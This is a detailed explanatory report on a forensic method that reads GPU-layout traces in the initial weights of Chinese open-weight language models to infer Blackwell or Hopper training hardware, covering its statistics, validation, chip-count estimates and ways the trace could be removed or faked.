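SeedPrints was not designed to identify hardware, and one of its results shows why a trace that survives training need not reveal the hardware used. Tong and colleagues repeated their experiment with untrained models on different types of GPU and found that models with the same seed favored the same tokens. If GPUs with different thread counts had generated the starting values under PyTorch's standard rule, most of the values in the large arrays would have changed places, and the favored tokens would probably have changed too. Most likely, the software generated the values on a CPU or the GPUs happened to share a thread count.

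## Tests of the method on known models and physical chips

DePue could not look up the seed or the thread count behind the models he examined, so he had to find both by trial. Owen describes a procedure with three main steps:

1. Regenerate the starting values for many candidate seeds and thread counts.
2. Compare each set with part of the published weights and keep the combination that matches best.
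3. Test that combination, without adjusting it, on weights that the search did not use.

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, DePue also ran the winning combination on a physical Blackwell chip.

### The cost of guessing

Six trillion combinations would be enough to try each of the about 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds with roughly 1,400 layouts. An investigator needs that many layouts because the thread count, the starting points and the splitting of arrays can all vary.

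The search takes more computation when the investigator has to compare more weights for each guess. If the surviving trace has a correlation of ρ with the starting values, a match reaches 8 sigma once the comparison covers (8/ρ)² weights. An unused vocabulary row, where ρ is close to 1, requires only about 64 weights. A correlation of 0.01 requires 640,000, and a correlation of 0.001 requires 64 million.

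Checking 6 trillion guesses at the seed against 5,000 weights each takes 3 × 10¹⁶ random numbers, which a GPU producing 100 billion a second could generate in three or four days. Using 64 million weights per guess would take the same GPU more than a century. It is therefore more efficient to find the seed using weights where the trace is strong, then use that seed to measure the fainter trace elsewhere. In a model without well-preserved rows, an investigator may have to settle for a short list of likely seeds. Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints*, which gets one of the model names wrong, says the analysis compared thousands of values from both preserved and trained weights. With 5,000 values, a correlation has to exceed about 0.11 to stand out among 6 trillion guesses, so a comparison of that size could find a seed in preserved rows but not in heavily trained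 weights.

### Why the best wrong guess reaches about 8 sigma

A correlation of 0.005 over 400 million weights is 100 sigma (0.005 × √400,000,000 = 0.005 × 20,000). To judge that score, an investigator has to know how high the best of 6 trillion wrong guesses would score by chance.

Results that arise by chance follow a bell curve, and the probability that a single one exceeds *z* sigma falls roughly as exp(−*z*²/2). After *M* guesses, the best of them should therefore lie near the point where *M* × exp(−*z*²/2) = 1, which gives

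*z* ≈ √(2 ln *M*).

For *M* = 6 trillion, ln *M* is about 29.4 and *z* is about 7.7. The exact bell curve gives 7.3. Unemployment Labs uses about 8, which is a little cautious because the probability that any of 6 trillion wrong guesses reaches 8 sigma is less than half a percent.

Even if DePue made a million times as many guesses as he counted, the threshold would rise only from 7.7 to 9.3 sigma. The matches he reports are far above that. The strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell models ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test in the report reaches 20 sigma. The table below converts these figures into the correlation they would require over 400 million weights, the number of perfectly preserved weights that would give the same result, and the number of wrong guesses needed to expect one such match by luck.

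| Strength | Correlation over 400 million weights | Perfectly preserved weights | Wrong guesses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 sigma | 0.0004 | 64 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 20 sigma | 0.001 | 400 | about 10⁸⁸ |
| 49 sigma | 0.0025 | 2,401 | about 10⁵²³ |
| 1,385 sigma | 0.069 | 1.9 million | a number with over 400,000 digits |

The third column suggests where the evidence comes from. A single row of 4,000 numbers unaltered by training or rounding would give 63 sigma. A model with rows of that width whose strongest result is 49 sigma probably has no such row, so its match must come from altered weights. A near-perfect match over 469 rows of 4,096 numbers, or 1.92 million values, would give about 1,386 sigma. DePue tested 469 rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a physical chip, so the top figure in the column may well come from that model.

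Finished weights have regularities, such as similar rows for related words. In many statistical tests, these regularities would make chance matches look more impressive than they are, but they do not here because the randomness is in the guesses. A wrong seed yields numbers unrelated to the model, and their correlation with any fixed list, however orderly, varies by about 1/√*N*. This assumes that Philox's output behaves like true randomness, which the statistical tests by Salmon and colleagues support.

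The search picks the best of 6 trillion combinations, so even a wrong combination can score well by chance on the weights used to select it. It has no such advantage on held-out weights, which the search did not use. The investigator tests only one combination on these weights, so a much lower threshold is enough. A wrong combination would exceed 5 sigma only about once in 3.5 million tests. This holds only if the investigator does not adjust the combination after seeing the held-out result, because each adjustment is another guess.

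Luck is therefore an implausible explanation for the six matches. But if the method infers the type of chip from the thread count incorrectly, it could still produce a wrong answer at 1,000 sigma, and the same mistake would affect the results on the held-out weights.

### Models with disclosed hardware

DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware. Unemployment Labs reports that the results matched the named hardware in every case.

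The method's record of 24 successes in 24 cases is good, but does not by itself establish a very low error rate. A method that failed one time in ten would still get 24 independent cases right about 8 percent of the time. The cases also may not be fully independent. When a developer builds a new model from an old one's weights, both carry the same starting values, so success on the second model adds little evidence.

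The method's score also means less if nearly all 24 models were trained on Hopper chips, because always answering "132 SMs" would then score almost as well. Probably few of the 24 have disclosed Blackwell training, since the Institute for Progress knew of no such models in December 2025. Unemployment Labs singles out one, Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra. According to Nvidia's technical report, one phase of the model's training used the GB200, and DePue's analysis gives 152 SMs, which is correct for that chip.

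Nemotron-3 Ultra is a useful test, though a slightly less strict one. Nvidia named the GB200 for only one phase, so a result of 132 or 148 would not clearly have been a failure, because DePue could have supposed that Nvidia generated the starting values on another chip. The success is still some evidence for the method, since the search could have returned many other numbers.

The SM counts are some of the best evidence that the method works. An error in the analysis could produce a peak at any count, such as 139, but the three peaks in the chart that Jones reproduces all match real data-center chips. The method also does not return a Blackwell result for every recent Chinese model. Several developers' newest readable models match Hopper, and DePue found no Nvidia trace in Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which the company says it trained on specialized AI chips.

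DePue knew the disclosed hardware when he made the comparison. This could have biased his choice of models more than his reading of the results, because a peak many sigma high at a single SM count leaves little to interpret. In a stricter test, someone else would choose the models and withhold their hardware until DePue had given his answers.

Developers' disclosure habits limit the size of such a test. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices Are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the Hugging Face platform in early May 2026, looking for hardware information in their descriptions, code pages and papers. As the title indicates, developers disclosed little. The pool is smaller still because a usable model must also retain a readable trace. Outsiders could add to the pool by training small models on rented chips and keeping the seeds and hardware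 secret from the investigator.

A disclosure is also only as reliable as the developer is honest. This is a minor concern for the Hopper models, because 24 developers' statements and DePue's results would have had to be wrong in matching ways. But the agreement between them cannot confirm which Hopper chip a developer used.

### Running the seeds on real chips

The search depends on a rule about how chips distribute random numbers, so misunderstanding the rule or making an error in the code that imitates it would affect every result. DePue checked the rule by running standard PyTorch on Nvidia hardware and comparing the output with the published weights.

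For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DePue used a B300 and 469 selected rows of starting values. The chip reproduced 461 of the rows with a correlation above 0.99, and in 445 of those every number matched to the last bit, according to Antipov (2026) in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*. An H100 did not reproduce the values.

Selecting the rows in advance does not weaken this result much, because no selection from a table of about 100,000 rows could find hundreds in which thousands of numbers agree exactly by chance. But DePue presumably chose rows that looked well preserved, so 461 out of 469 is not an estimate of how many rows survive in the whole model.

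The H100 served as a control. Its failure indicates that the recovered seed was not enough by itself to bring about the match.

DeepSeek's software probably did not apply weight decay to the 445 rows that match bit for bit, since weight decay would have shrunk them. Of the other 24 rows, 16 have a correlation above 0.99 and 8 have a lower one. Their tokens may have occurred a few times in the training text, which would have changed the values slightly.

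Much less material survived in Kimi K3. DePue had only 13 rows to test, and he reproduced all of them on a GB200 with the seed he had recovered. Thirteen rows are still plenty for a statistical test. If each has 4,000 numbers, a near-perfect match across all 52,000 has a significance of about 228 sigma. Jones notes that DePue rented the GB200, so other researchers can repeat the experiment without owning a Blackwell system.

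These runs confirm that a B300 and a GB200 can produce the starting values in the two models. A B200 or a GB300 would produce the same values. DePue did not report testing four of the models on a physical chip. One of them, Kimi K3.1-Pro, has the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be the same model with further training, so the GB200 run also supports the result for Kimi K3.1-Pro. For the other three, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Ling-3.1-flash, the case depends on the search, the held-out weights and the evidence that the method works elsewhere.

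### Could AMD chips have left the same trace?

A physical match proves that a chip could have generated the starting values, but so could another chip with the same thread count. DePue identified one realistic candidate, AMD's MI300X, which has 304 processing units that play the same role as Nvidia's SMs. With all 304 in use, it would run 622,592 threads and an investigator would see a peak at 304. But an operator can restrict the chip to fewer units. DePue set an MI300X to use 148 and 152 units, and Owen reports that the chip reproduced the two Blackwell layouts.

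DePue tried to tell the two makers' chips apart by looking for small differences in how they carry out a single calculation. Philox works with whole numbers, so it gives identical results on both. The differences probably come from the next step, which turns Philox's output into values from a bell curve. That step uses functions such as logarithms, which chips approximate, and the two makers' approximations can differ in the last digit.

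Most of these disagreements would disappear when a developer rounds the weights to a shorter format. A few would remain because the value is so close to a rounding boundary that the two makers' results fall on opposite sides. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DePue found 377 values for which AMD and Nvidia chips produce different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none.

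The remaining 14 values matched neither maker, possibly because training changed them slightly, and they hardly affect the conclusion. If an AMD chip had generated the starting values, most of the 377 should match AMD, but none did. Training would have had to move 363 of them, by a strange coincidence, to exactly the numbers that an Nvidia chip produces.

The same test could not settle the question for the other five models. It needs values preserved to the last digit, whereas the search needs only a correlation. Ordinary trained weights are useless here because even a small correction during training is much larger than the difference between the two makers' chips. Unused rows may also fail if weight decay has shrunk them, because the developer's software will have rounded the values again. The GB200 run does not settle the question for Kimi K3 either, because an MI300X set to 152 units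 has the same layout.

Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely for these five. According to Owen, it argues that the developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way. That may slightly overstate the difficulty, because only the chips that generate the starting values would need the setting. But a developer would have little apparent reason to restrict even those chips, since half of each one would sit idle unless that half ran as a separate device.

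The AMD explanation is weakest for MiniMax-M3, whose layout has 148 units. That is exactly the number in a B200 or B300, but it is not a natural choice for a 304-unit chip. The other four models have layouts of 152 units, which is half of an MI300X, and a developer might conceivably divide a chip in two. One of the four is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but DeepSeek released it in the same month as V4-Flash, for which the AMD explanation has failed. The explanation is therefore most plausible for the two Kimi models and Ling-3.1-flash, but even there it requires two companies to have independently chosen an unusual setting that happens to match Nvidia's newest systems.

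If the chips were made by AMD, the conclusion about Blackwell would change, but the chips would still be restricted, because exporting the MI300X to China also requires a licence.

### The public code and the lack of a full replication

DePue has put code and sample weights on GitHub. Jones describes the contents as selected rows and scripts for five models, one of which is the older DeepSeek-V3, so the repository can cover at most four of the six Blackwell models. Readers can run the scripts to repeat DePue's comparisons and check whether the numbers match as he says.

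Successfully replaying a comparison mainly confirms that DePue's calculation gives his result, because he chose the rows, wrote the scripts and supplied the answers. Jones makes the same point when he distinguishes releasing code from independent replication.

A skeptical reader can go further with little computation. DePue had to try trillions of combinations, but someone who already has the seed and layout needs to regenerate the starting values only once. The reader can download the developer's official files and confirm that the sample rows come from them. They can then regenerate the starting values for rows or arrays that DePue did not select and look for a match. Varying the thread count with the seed fixed would show whether the peak lies at 148 or 152. None of this requires a Blackwell chip, because ordinary software can imitate any layout. Only the comparison between Nvidia and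 AMD depends on the last digits that real hardware produces.

Five sets of rows are less useful for checking the full search, the results for the 24 models with disclosed hardware, and the cases in which DePue found no readable trace. Ideally, an independent group would write its own code from PyTorch's published rules to avoid repeating any error in DePue's code.

Antipov reported that, as of 16 November 2026, nobody had independently confirmed all of the findings. Press coverage up to that date contained no technical rebuttal either, but outsiders had had only four days to repeat a search of this size. The closest independent support is the SeedPrints work by Tong and colleagues, which makes DePue's premise more credible but does not test his seeds, his thread counts or the models he examined.

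The public argument has so far been more about wording than about calculations. DePue announced on X that he had found "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had built their newest models on Blackwell chips. His report says more cautiously that the hardware fingerprint supports the inference of Blackwell training "without proving" it. PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) calls the evidence circumstantial, while TechCrunch, according to Owen, wrote that the companies had trained the models on the restricted chips. The report's wording is the most accurate of these, because even the nearly conclusive evidence for V4-Flash concerns only the chips that generated the starting values.

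## Survey of Chinese open-weight models

In January 2026, every DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group model that DePue could read had a Hopper layout. By October, each company had released at least one model with a Blackwell layout. The table lists the models that Unemployment Labs uses to document the change.

| Developer | Model | Release | SM count | Chip class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 132 | Hopper |
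| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 148 | Blackwell (B200 or B300) |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 152 | Blackwell (GB200 or GB300) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 132 | Hopper |
| | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 132 | Hopper |
| | Kimi K2.7-Code | about June 2026 | 132, with a small part at 148 | Hopper, with a small Blackwell part |
| | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 152 | Blackwell (GB200 or GB300) |
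| | Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | 152 | Blackwell (GB200 or GB300) |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | April 2026 | 132 | Hopper |
| | MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | 148 | Blackwell (B200 or B300) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | August 2026 | 132 | Hopper |
| | Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | 152 | Blackwell (GB200 or GB300) |

Developers start using chips well before they release the models trained on them. DePue assumes that most of these training runs took two to three months, and developers usually spend more time refining a model before they publish it. MiniMax therefore probably generated M3's starting values by April, the month it released M2.7. Ant Group probably had Ling-3.1-flash under way by August, when it released Ling-3.0-flash. Both companies seem to have used the two generations of chips at the same time for a while. Ling-3.1-flash must have begun from new starting values, not from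 Ling-3.0-flash's trained weights, because the two models have different layouts.

DeepSeek and Moonshot each have models with both Blackwell layouts, so each apparently had access to more than one kind of Blackwell system.

### Developers without a Blackwell trace

The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all have Hopper layouts. This doesn't show that the five companies lack Blackwell chips, because a developer may have newer models that DePue couldn't read, and its newest readable model may continue from weights that the developer first generated years ago.

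One model can reveal little about a company's hardware. Zhipu's GLM language models match Hopper, but Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) quotes a job advertisement in which Zhipu says it trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips. A survey of the language models alone would miss its use of Chinese chips. Zhipu was also the only notable developer that Hugging Face found to have disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips.

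DePue found no Nvidia layout in the weights of Meituan's LongCat-2.0. This is consistent with the company's statement that it trained the model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large clusters of chips designed specifically for AI. LongCat-2.0 is the only model in the survey whose missing trace fits a public statement. But a model trained on Nvidia chips can also lack a readable trace, for example if the developer generated the starting values on a CPU, chose a long random seed or used strong weight decay.

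The missing trace is stronger evidence that Meituan used other chips if few models trained on Nvidia chips are unreadable. If half of all models trained on Nvidia chips were unreadable, and models trained on other chips never showed an Nvidia layout, the missing trace would double the odds that Meituan used other chips. If nine in ten were unreadable, it would raise the odds by only about 11 percent. Outside evidence gives some reason for caution if Meituan's chips are Chinese. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing trends, thinks Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely use them for pre-training large models, which is the long main phase of training.

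### From starting values to training

The survey's main limit is that a layout identifies the chip that generated a model's starting values, while the policy question is usually about the chips that did the training. A single GPU that produces 100 billion random numbers a second could generate starting values for all 2.78 trillion of Kimi K3's weights in about half a minute, but training the model takes thousands of chips and probably several months.

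In principle, then, Moonshot could have initialized K3 on one rented GB200 and trained it on other hardware, but that would have been inconvenient. According to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an analysis on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, K3's weights take up about 5.56 terabytes in a 16-bit format, enough to fill more than 70 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A single chip would have to generate the weights piece by piece and save each piece to disk. It is simpler for each chip in the training cluster to generate its own share, since the model has to be spread across the cluster anyway.

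DePue's 24 test cases also suggest that developers normally use the same type of chip to generate a model's starting values and to train it. His method identifies the hardware that generated the starting values, and its results agreed with the training hardware that developers disclosed. Mismatches could be more common among the newer models, because a company that is changing chip generations has more than one type available, unlike a company that owns only Hopper chips.

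DeepSeek's two V4 models, V4-Flash and V4-Pro, have different layouts. This is a smaller clue that each model began on its own training cluster. If the company had prepared all its models on one spare machine before sending them to a cluster, the two would probably share a layout.

The evidence about Kimi K3 is more mixed. *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5* (James, 2026) reports that Moonshot's disclosures point to export-grade Nvidia chips and GPUs from another, unnamed maker. The analysis on 华尔街见闻 supposes that Moonshot had the computing power of several thousand Hopper chips but no large installation of GB200 racks, which link 72 chips each. It acknowledges that Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used for K3's main training run, or how many. If the supposition is right, K3's 152-SM layout could come from a small number of GB200s that did only part of the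 work. But it may be wrong, because according to the US government, Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*).

Training on Blackwell is still the most likely explanation for the six models as a group, because a developer would gain no obvious technical benefit from starting a model on scarce new chips and then moving all the training to older ones. However, the layout cannot show whether the whole run used Blackwell chips or moved to another cluster partway through.

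### Inherited and mixed traces

A model's starting values also remain part of any later model that a developer builds from its weights. Suppose the first round of training adds Δ₁ to the starting values *w*₀, and a second round, perhaps years later and on other chips, adds Δ₂. The new model's weights are

*w* = *w*₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂.

Only *w*₀ carries the layout, so the second round leaves no hardware fingerprint of its own.

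This makes it hard to date DeepSeek's change to Blackwell. DeepSeek made V3.2 by training V3 on about 946 billion more tokens, according to the technical overview *DeepSeek V4*. V3.2 should therefore have V3's Hopper layout even if DeepSeek did all the additional training on Blackwell chips. The company trained V4 from scratch, which required new starting values. The layouts show that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell when it started V4, but they would look the same if the company had already been using the chips for a year.

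Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot posted about six weeks before K3, contains two layouts. Moonshot built it on Hopper-era weights, but a small part of the model matches a B200 or B300. Moonshot probably added a new component to an old model. An added layer or a set of new vocabulary entries has no trained weights to start from, so the software generates starting values, whose layout depends on the chip in use at the time.

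A label for K2.7-Code should mention both Hopper and Blackwell. Nearly all of its weights began on Hopper, but the small new part is better evidence of which chips Moonshot was using in the months before June 2026. Moonshot probably also used the chips that generated the new part for some of the model's later training, since that part has to learn to work with the rest of the model. An investigator who tested only the largest arrays would have found the Hopper layout and missed the more recent one.

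Kimi K3.1-Pro presents the opposite problem, because it is a new release that may contain no new hardware evidence. It shares a seed with K3, but this doesn't establish that it is K3 with further training, since Moonshot could have used the same seed for two separate runs. Comparing the trained weights could settle the question. Two separate runs from identical starting values would learn different changes to those values, while a model trained further from K3 would retain most of the changes K3 had learned. If K3.1-Pro is a descendant of K3, the six Blackwell models come from only five initializations, and the November release is not evidence of what hardware Moonshot was using in November.

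Cisco's *Models Dont Have Passports* (2026) examines whether a model's origin can still be detected after another publisher has trained it further and released it. Its test case is Nvidia's Nemotron family. Public documentation shows that Nvidia built some Nemotron models from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen, and others from its own base models or Meta's Llama. Cisco compares the models using its Model Provenance Kit, which calculates a similarity score from the weights, and VAIL, a separately developed method that compares how the models behave when they run.

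A Nemotron model built on Qwen should carry the layout of the chips on which Alibaba started training Qwen, so it would be a mistake to attribute that layout to Nvidia, which published the model. The same mistake is possible when a small Chinese company fine-tunes a DeepSeek model. An investigator therefore needs to establish which earlier model, if any, a release was built on before using its layout as evidence about the company that released it.

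How a developer reuses a model determines whether the trace carries over. A Cisco blog post distinguishes fine-tuning an existing model from distillation, which means training a new model to imitate a more capable model's outputs. A fine-tuned model inherits the original's starting values. A distilled model usually begins from new random numbers, so its layout points to the hardware of the company that distilled it. A model merged from several descendants of the same base should keep that base's layout, because averaging their weights preserves the shared starting values.

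### How many chips the training runs needed

A layout doesn't depend on the number of chips in a cluster, so DePue estimated the size of the training runs separately, from the amount of arithmetic each model required. His formula is

number of chips = 6 × *P* × *D* / (throughput × 0.35 × length of run),

where *P* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Parameters are essentially the weights. The active ones are those a model uses for each token, and large models are often divided into "experts", only a few of which work on any one token. Kimi K3 has 896 such experts and uses about 16 at a time, so only about 104 billion of its 2.78 trillion parameters are active.

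The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per active weight for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and computing the corrections to the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as that. The 0.35 is the fraction of their maximum speed that chips are assumed to reach, since they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

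DeepSeek-V3 is a useful check because DeepSeek disclosed the necessary figures, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Training required 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
2. An H800 performs up to about 990 trillion sixteen-bit operations per second. At 35 percent of that speed, it completes about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.
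3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 110,000 chip-days (one chip-day is one chip working for one day).

The formula's estimate works out to 54 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours, or 111,000 chip-days, for the main training run, so the formula is accurate to about 1 percent in this case.

DePue estimates that V3 was trained on 2,000 to 2,500 chips, which corresponds to a run of about 44 to 55 days. If he had used the two to three months he assumes for most of the Blackwell models, he would have got about 1,200 to 1,800 chips, somewhat below the true number. The check therefore shows that the formula works when the inputs are known, but not that DePue's guesses about the other models are right.

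Those guesses matter a great deal because, according to Emergent, DeepSeek is the only one of the four developers that disclosed its token counts. The table below applies the formula to Kimi K3 for three possible token counts, using the B200's maximum speed of about 2,250 trillion sixteen-bit operations per second, which is close to the GB200's.

| Training tokens | Chips for a two-month run | Chips for a three-month run |
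|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion | 3,100 | 2,000 |
| 30 trillion | 4,600 | 3,100 |
| 40 trillion | 6,100 | 4,100 |

DePue's published estimates for K3 differ from each other about as much as the rows of this table do. The first version of his report, from 12 November 2026, gave 2,000 to 3,000 chips, with a possible range of 1,000 to 8,000. Four days later, Antipov attributed to him an estimate of about 4,500. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro also rose, from 2,000–2,500 to about 3,000. The higher figures are more recent and probably reflect a revision, so they are better to cite as DePue's current view. A larger assumed token count would explain the change for K3. V4 was trained on 32 to 33 trillion tokens, and training K3 on a similar number in two months would take about 5,000 chips.

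DePue's first best estimates for all five training runs add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips. His later total is about 12,000, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. According to Owen, DePue says plainly in the report that he is not confident in his size estimates, and the wide ranges are consistent with this.

All these figures also assume that each model was trained on the type of chip that generated its starting values. A Hopper H800 has a little under half the maximum speed of a Blackwell B200, so the work of 4,500 Blackwell chips would take roughly 10,000 Hopper chips. The estimates measure how much computing a model needed and are not independent evidence that its developer had thousands of Blackwell chips.

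DePue priced the chips at about $70,000 each, based on a *Wall Street Journal* report that 36,000 Blackwell chips for the Chinese company ByteDance, in Malaysia, would cost more than $2.5 billion. He first estimated $150 million to $200 million for the largest cluster and more than $500 million for all five. At the same price per chip, the later figures imply about $315 million for K3 and $840 million for the five runs.

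These amounts are the cost of buying the hardware, which lasts for years and can train many models. Renting 4,500 chips for two months would take about 6.5 million chip-hours, or $32 million at an assumed price of $5 per hour. The estimates also leave out experiments, failed runs and the chips that serve finished models to customers. Unemployment Labs thinks the developers' total spending on export-controlled GPUs is probably in the billions of dollars, but the weights of five models are far from enough evidence for that figure.

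### Chips that leave no public weights

DePue could examine only published models. If a company keeps its best models on its own servers, outsiders cannot test them, and even a company that publishes its flagship model rarely releases the many smaller ones it trains as experiments. Chips used only to run finished models also leave no trace in the weights, because the starting values were set before those chips were used.

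The survey is better evidence that a developer had some access to Blackwell chips than of how much access it had. It also cannot rank the ten developers by access, because they differ in how often they publish, how often they start a model from scratch, and how well their training methods preserve the starting values. For example, Alibaba could have more Blackwell chips than MiniMax even if its readable models contain only Hopper layouts.

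The survey could miss a large amount of hardware. The 36,000 chips that the *Wall Street Journal* reported for ByteDance are three times DePue's later estimate for all five training runs combined. If ByteDance used them only for models it never released, no analysis of published weights would detect them.

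## How the trace can be removed or imitated

Before DePue's report, the developers in his survey probably did not know that their published weights could reveal which chips had generated the starting values. A developer that wants to hide its hardware can now generate starting values that are the same on every chip, alter the weights before release, or stop publishing weights. It can also imitate the layout of a chip it never used. Most of these steps take little effort, so a model whose training begins today is weaker evidence of the chips used than DeepSeek-V4 or Kimi K3.

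### Starting values that are the same on every chip

If the software assigns the starting values to cells in an order that does not depend on the chip, they are just as random and have the same spread. For the finished model, this is equivalent to using a different seed, so there is no reason to expect a loss of quality.

This also takes little work, since an engineer has to change and test one part of the software. Generating the values on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU takes longer, but at an assumed billion numbers per second, even Kimi K3's 2.78 trillion weights would take about 46 minutes.

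An outsider would struggle to recognize this as concealment. Salmon and colleagues recommended chip-independent random numbers in 2011 because they make errors easier to track down, and a developer could give the same reason. An investigator who guessed the seed would find a match, but it would contain no information about the hardware. PyTorch's developers have changed the library's random-fill code before. If they made its output independent of the chip, the trace would vanish from most new models without anyone trying to hide anything.

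A long random seed gives weaker protection, because anyone who finds the seed can still identify the chip's layout. In a well-preserved vocabulary row, about 100 weights are enough to check a guess. Trying all 18 quintillion 64-bit seeds, for one layout and one starting point, would take nearly 600 years on a GPU that produces 100 billion numbers a second, or about three weeks on 10,000 such GPUs. A government could run that search for an important model. If only the faint trace in ordinary weights survives, checking each guess takes millions of weights, and even a government could not complete the search.

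A developer has to make these choices before training. Moonshot could not apply them to K3 now without repeating the whole training run. The developer also has to apply them to every part it adds later, because a small new component can reveal a chip that the rest of the model does not, as in Kimi K2.7-Code.

If DeepSeek's next model trained from scratch had no readable trace, people would notice, because both V3 and V4 had one. But they would not know how to interpret its absence. Hugging Face found that developers seldom disclose their training hardware, so there would usually be no public statement to compare with the missing trace.

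### Altering weights before release

A developer can still edit the weights file after training. The easiest rows to overwrite are those for vocabulary entries that never occurred in training. Overwriting them does not change how the model behaves on text without those entries. A developer may also have an innocent reason to do this, since Liu and colleagues found that near-zero rows can stall further training.

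The faint trace in the ordinary weights is harder to remove because it extends over hundreds of millions of numbers. Adding random noise barely affects it. If the noise is *r* times as large as the typical weight, a match of *S* sigma falls to

*S* / √(1 + *r*²).

Adding noise a tenth as large as the weights lowers a 20-sigma match only to 19.9 sigma. Noise as large as the weights would ruin the model and still leave a 14-sigma match. Getting the match below the 8 sigma expected from chance would take noise 2.3 times as large as the weights.

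However, a developer knows its own seed, so it can work out which part of each weight comes from the starting value and remove only that part. At a correlation of 0.001, this would change a typical weight by about 0.1%, less than the rounding error many weights already have in a 16-bit file, so the model's quality would hardly suffer. The difficulty is removing the right amount, because removing too little leaves a weaker match and removing too much creates a negative correlation, which a search can detect just as well.

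A developer can also reorder a model's internal units without changing its outputs, which moves the starting values out of the cells where an investigator expects them. *AWM*, a method for identifying a model's ancestor from its weights, handles a similar problem with a standard mathematical technique for finding the best one-to-one pairing between two sets. An investigator who already had a likely seed could use the same technique to put the units back in order, if enough of the trace survived in each unit.

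*AWM* is also designed to recognize a model's ancestor after extensive further training. This limits what a developer can achieve by removing the trace from a new version of a model it has already published. For example, if Moonshot removed every trace from a successor to K3, an investigator who could show that the successor descends from K3 could still use K3's layout to identify the chips that generated the starting values.

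Replacing the files of a published model would be worse than doing nothing, because anyone with the old files could compare them with the new ones and list every number that had changed. Skillful editing before a first release would probably go unnoticed, because there would be no earlier copy to compare with.

Even clumsy editing could weaken part of the evidence. DePue ruled out AMD chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by comparing the last digits of 377 values. Tiny random changes to those values would have destroyed that comparison but left the layout easy to read. An investigator could still have found 148 units, but could not have told whether they belonged to a Blackwell chip or a specially configured AMD one.

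### Keeping the weights private

A developer that publishes no weights leaves outsiders nothing to examine. Withholding weights doesn't affect the model's quality, but it hurts the developer commercially. According to an issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), Chinese open-weight models have caught up with foreign competitors, or even pulled ahead, in capability and adoption. Their developers are trying various ways to turn that adoption into income. The Chinese government also supports open-weight development, so a company that stopped publishing weights might disappoint officials.

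Everyone would see that a company had stopped publishing, but few could tell why. According to the Stanford brief, it is uncertain whether businesses built on free models can last. A company might keep its next model private to charge for it.

A developer that only wanted to hide which chips it used would have little reason to go this far, since changing how it generates starting values is much easier. It could also keep its best model private and publish a smaller one that imitates it. If the smaller model began on Hopper chips, its layout would correctly indicate Hopper but provide no information about the larger model.

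### Planting a false layout

A developer can also choose a layout that doesn't match its chips. A layout is a rule for placing numbers, and software can apply that rule for any SM count on almost any machine. A developer with Blackwell chips could therefore give a model a Hopper layout, and one with only Hopper chips could do the reverse. Neither choice should affect the model's quality.

If the developer plants the layout before training, the tests in DePue's report offer little protection. Because the planted numbers really are the model's starting values, they would match at the same high significance on both the held-out weights and those used in the search, and a physical chip of the imitated type would reproduce them. Differences in the last digit might show that the developer had used another maker's hardware. But DePue used that test to separate Nvidia from AMD, and it would not necessarily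 separate one Nvidia generation from another.

Some methods tie the evidence to a physical chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing individual GPUs by characteristics of their hardware. They worry that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its secret key and use it to fake the chip's location. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. An impostor would have to reproduce the behavior of one particular chip, which is harder than reproducing a layout from knowledge of PyTorch's code.

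Planting a layout after training is riskier. A developer, or anyone else with the files, could add a faint false pattern to the finished weights. The real trace would remain underneath unless they also removed it, and two layouts in the same array would be a strong sign of tampering. (Kimi K2.7-Code also has two layouts, but they are in different parts of the model.) If an outsider doctored a copy to incriminate the developer, investigators could easily expose the change by comparing the copy with the developer's official files.

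Developers that use Blackwell chips but want to appear to use Hopper have the clearest motive to plant a layout. Doing so could help them avoid questions about how they obtained the chips and protect their suppliers. A company that told Beijing it had trained on Chinese chips would instead want no Nvidia layout.

Hardly anyone would gain from a false Blackwell layout. A start-up might want investors to think it had the newest hardware, but it would invite a US government investigation. A rival or foreign agency that wanted to incriminate a developer would need access to the developer's software before training began or to its official files afterward.

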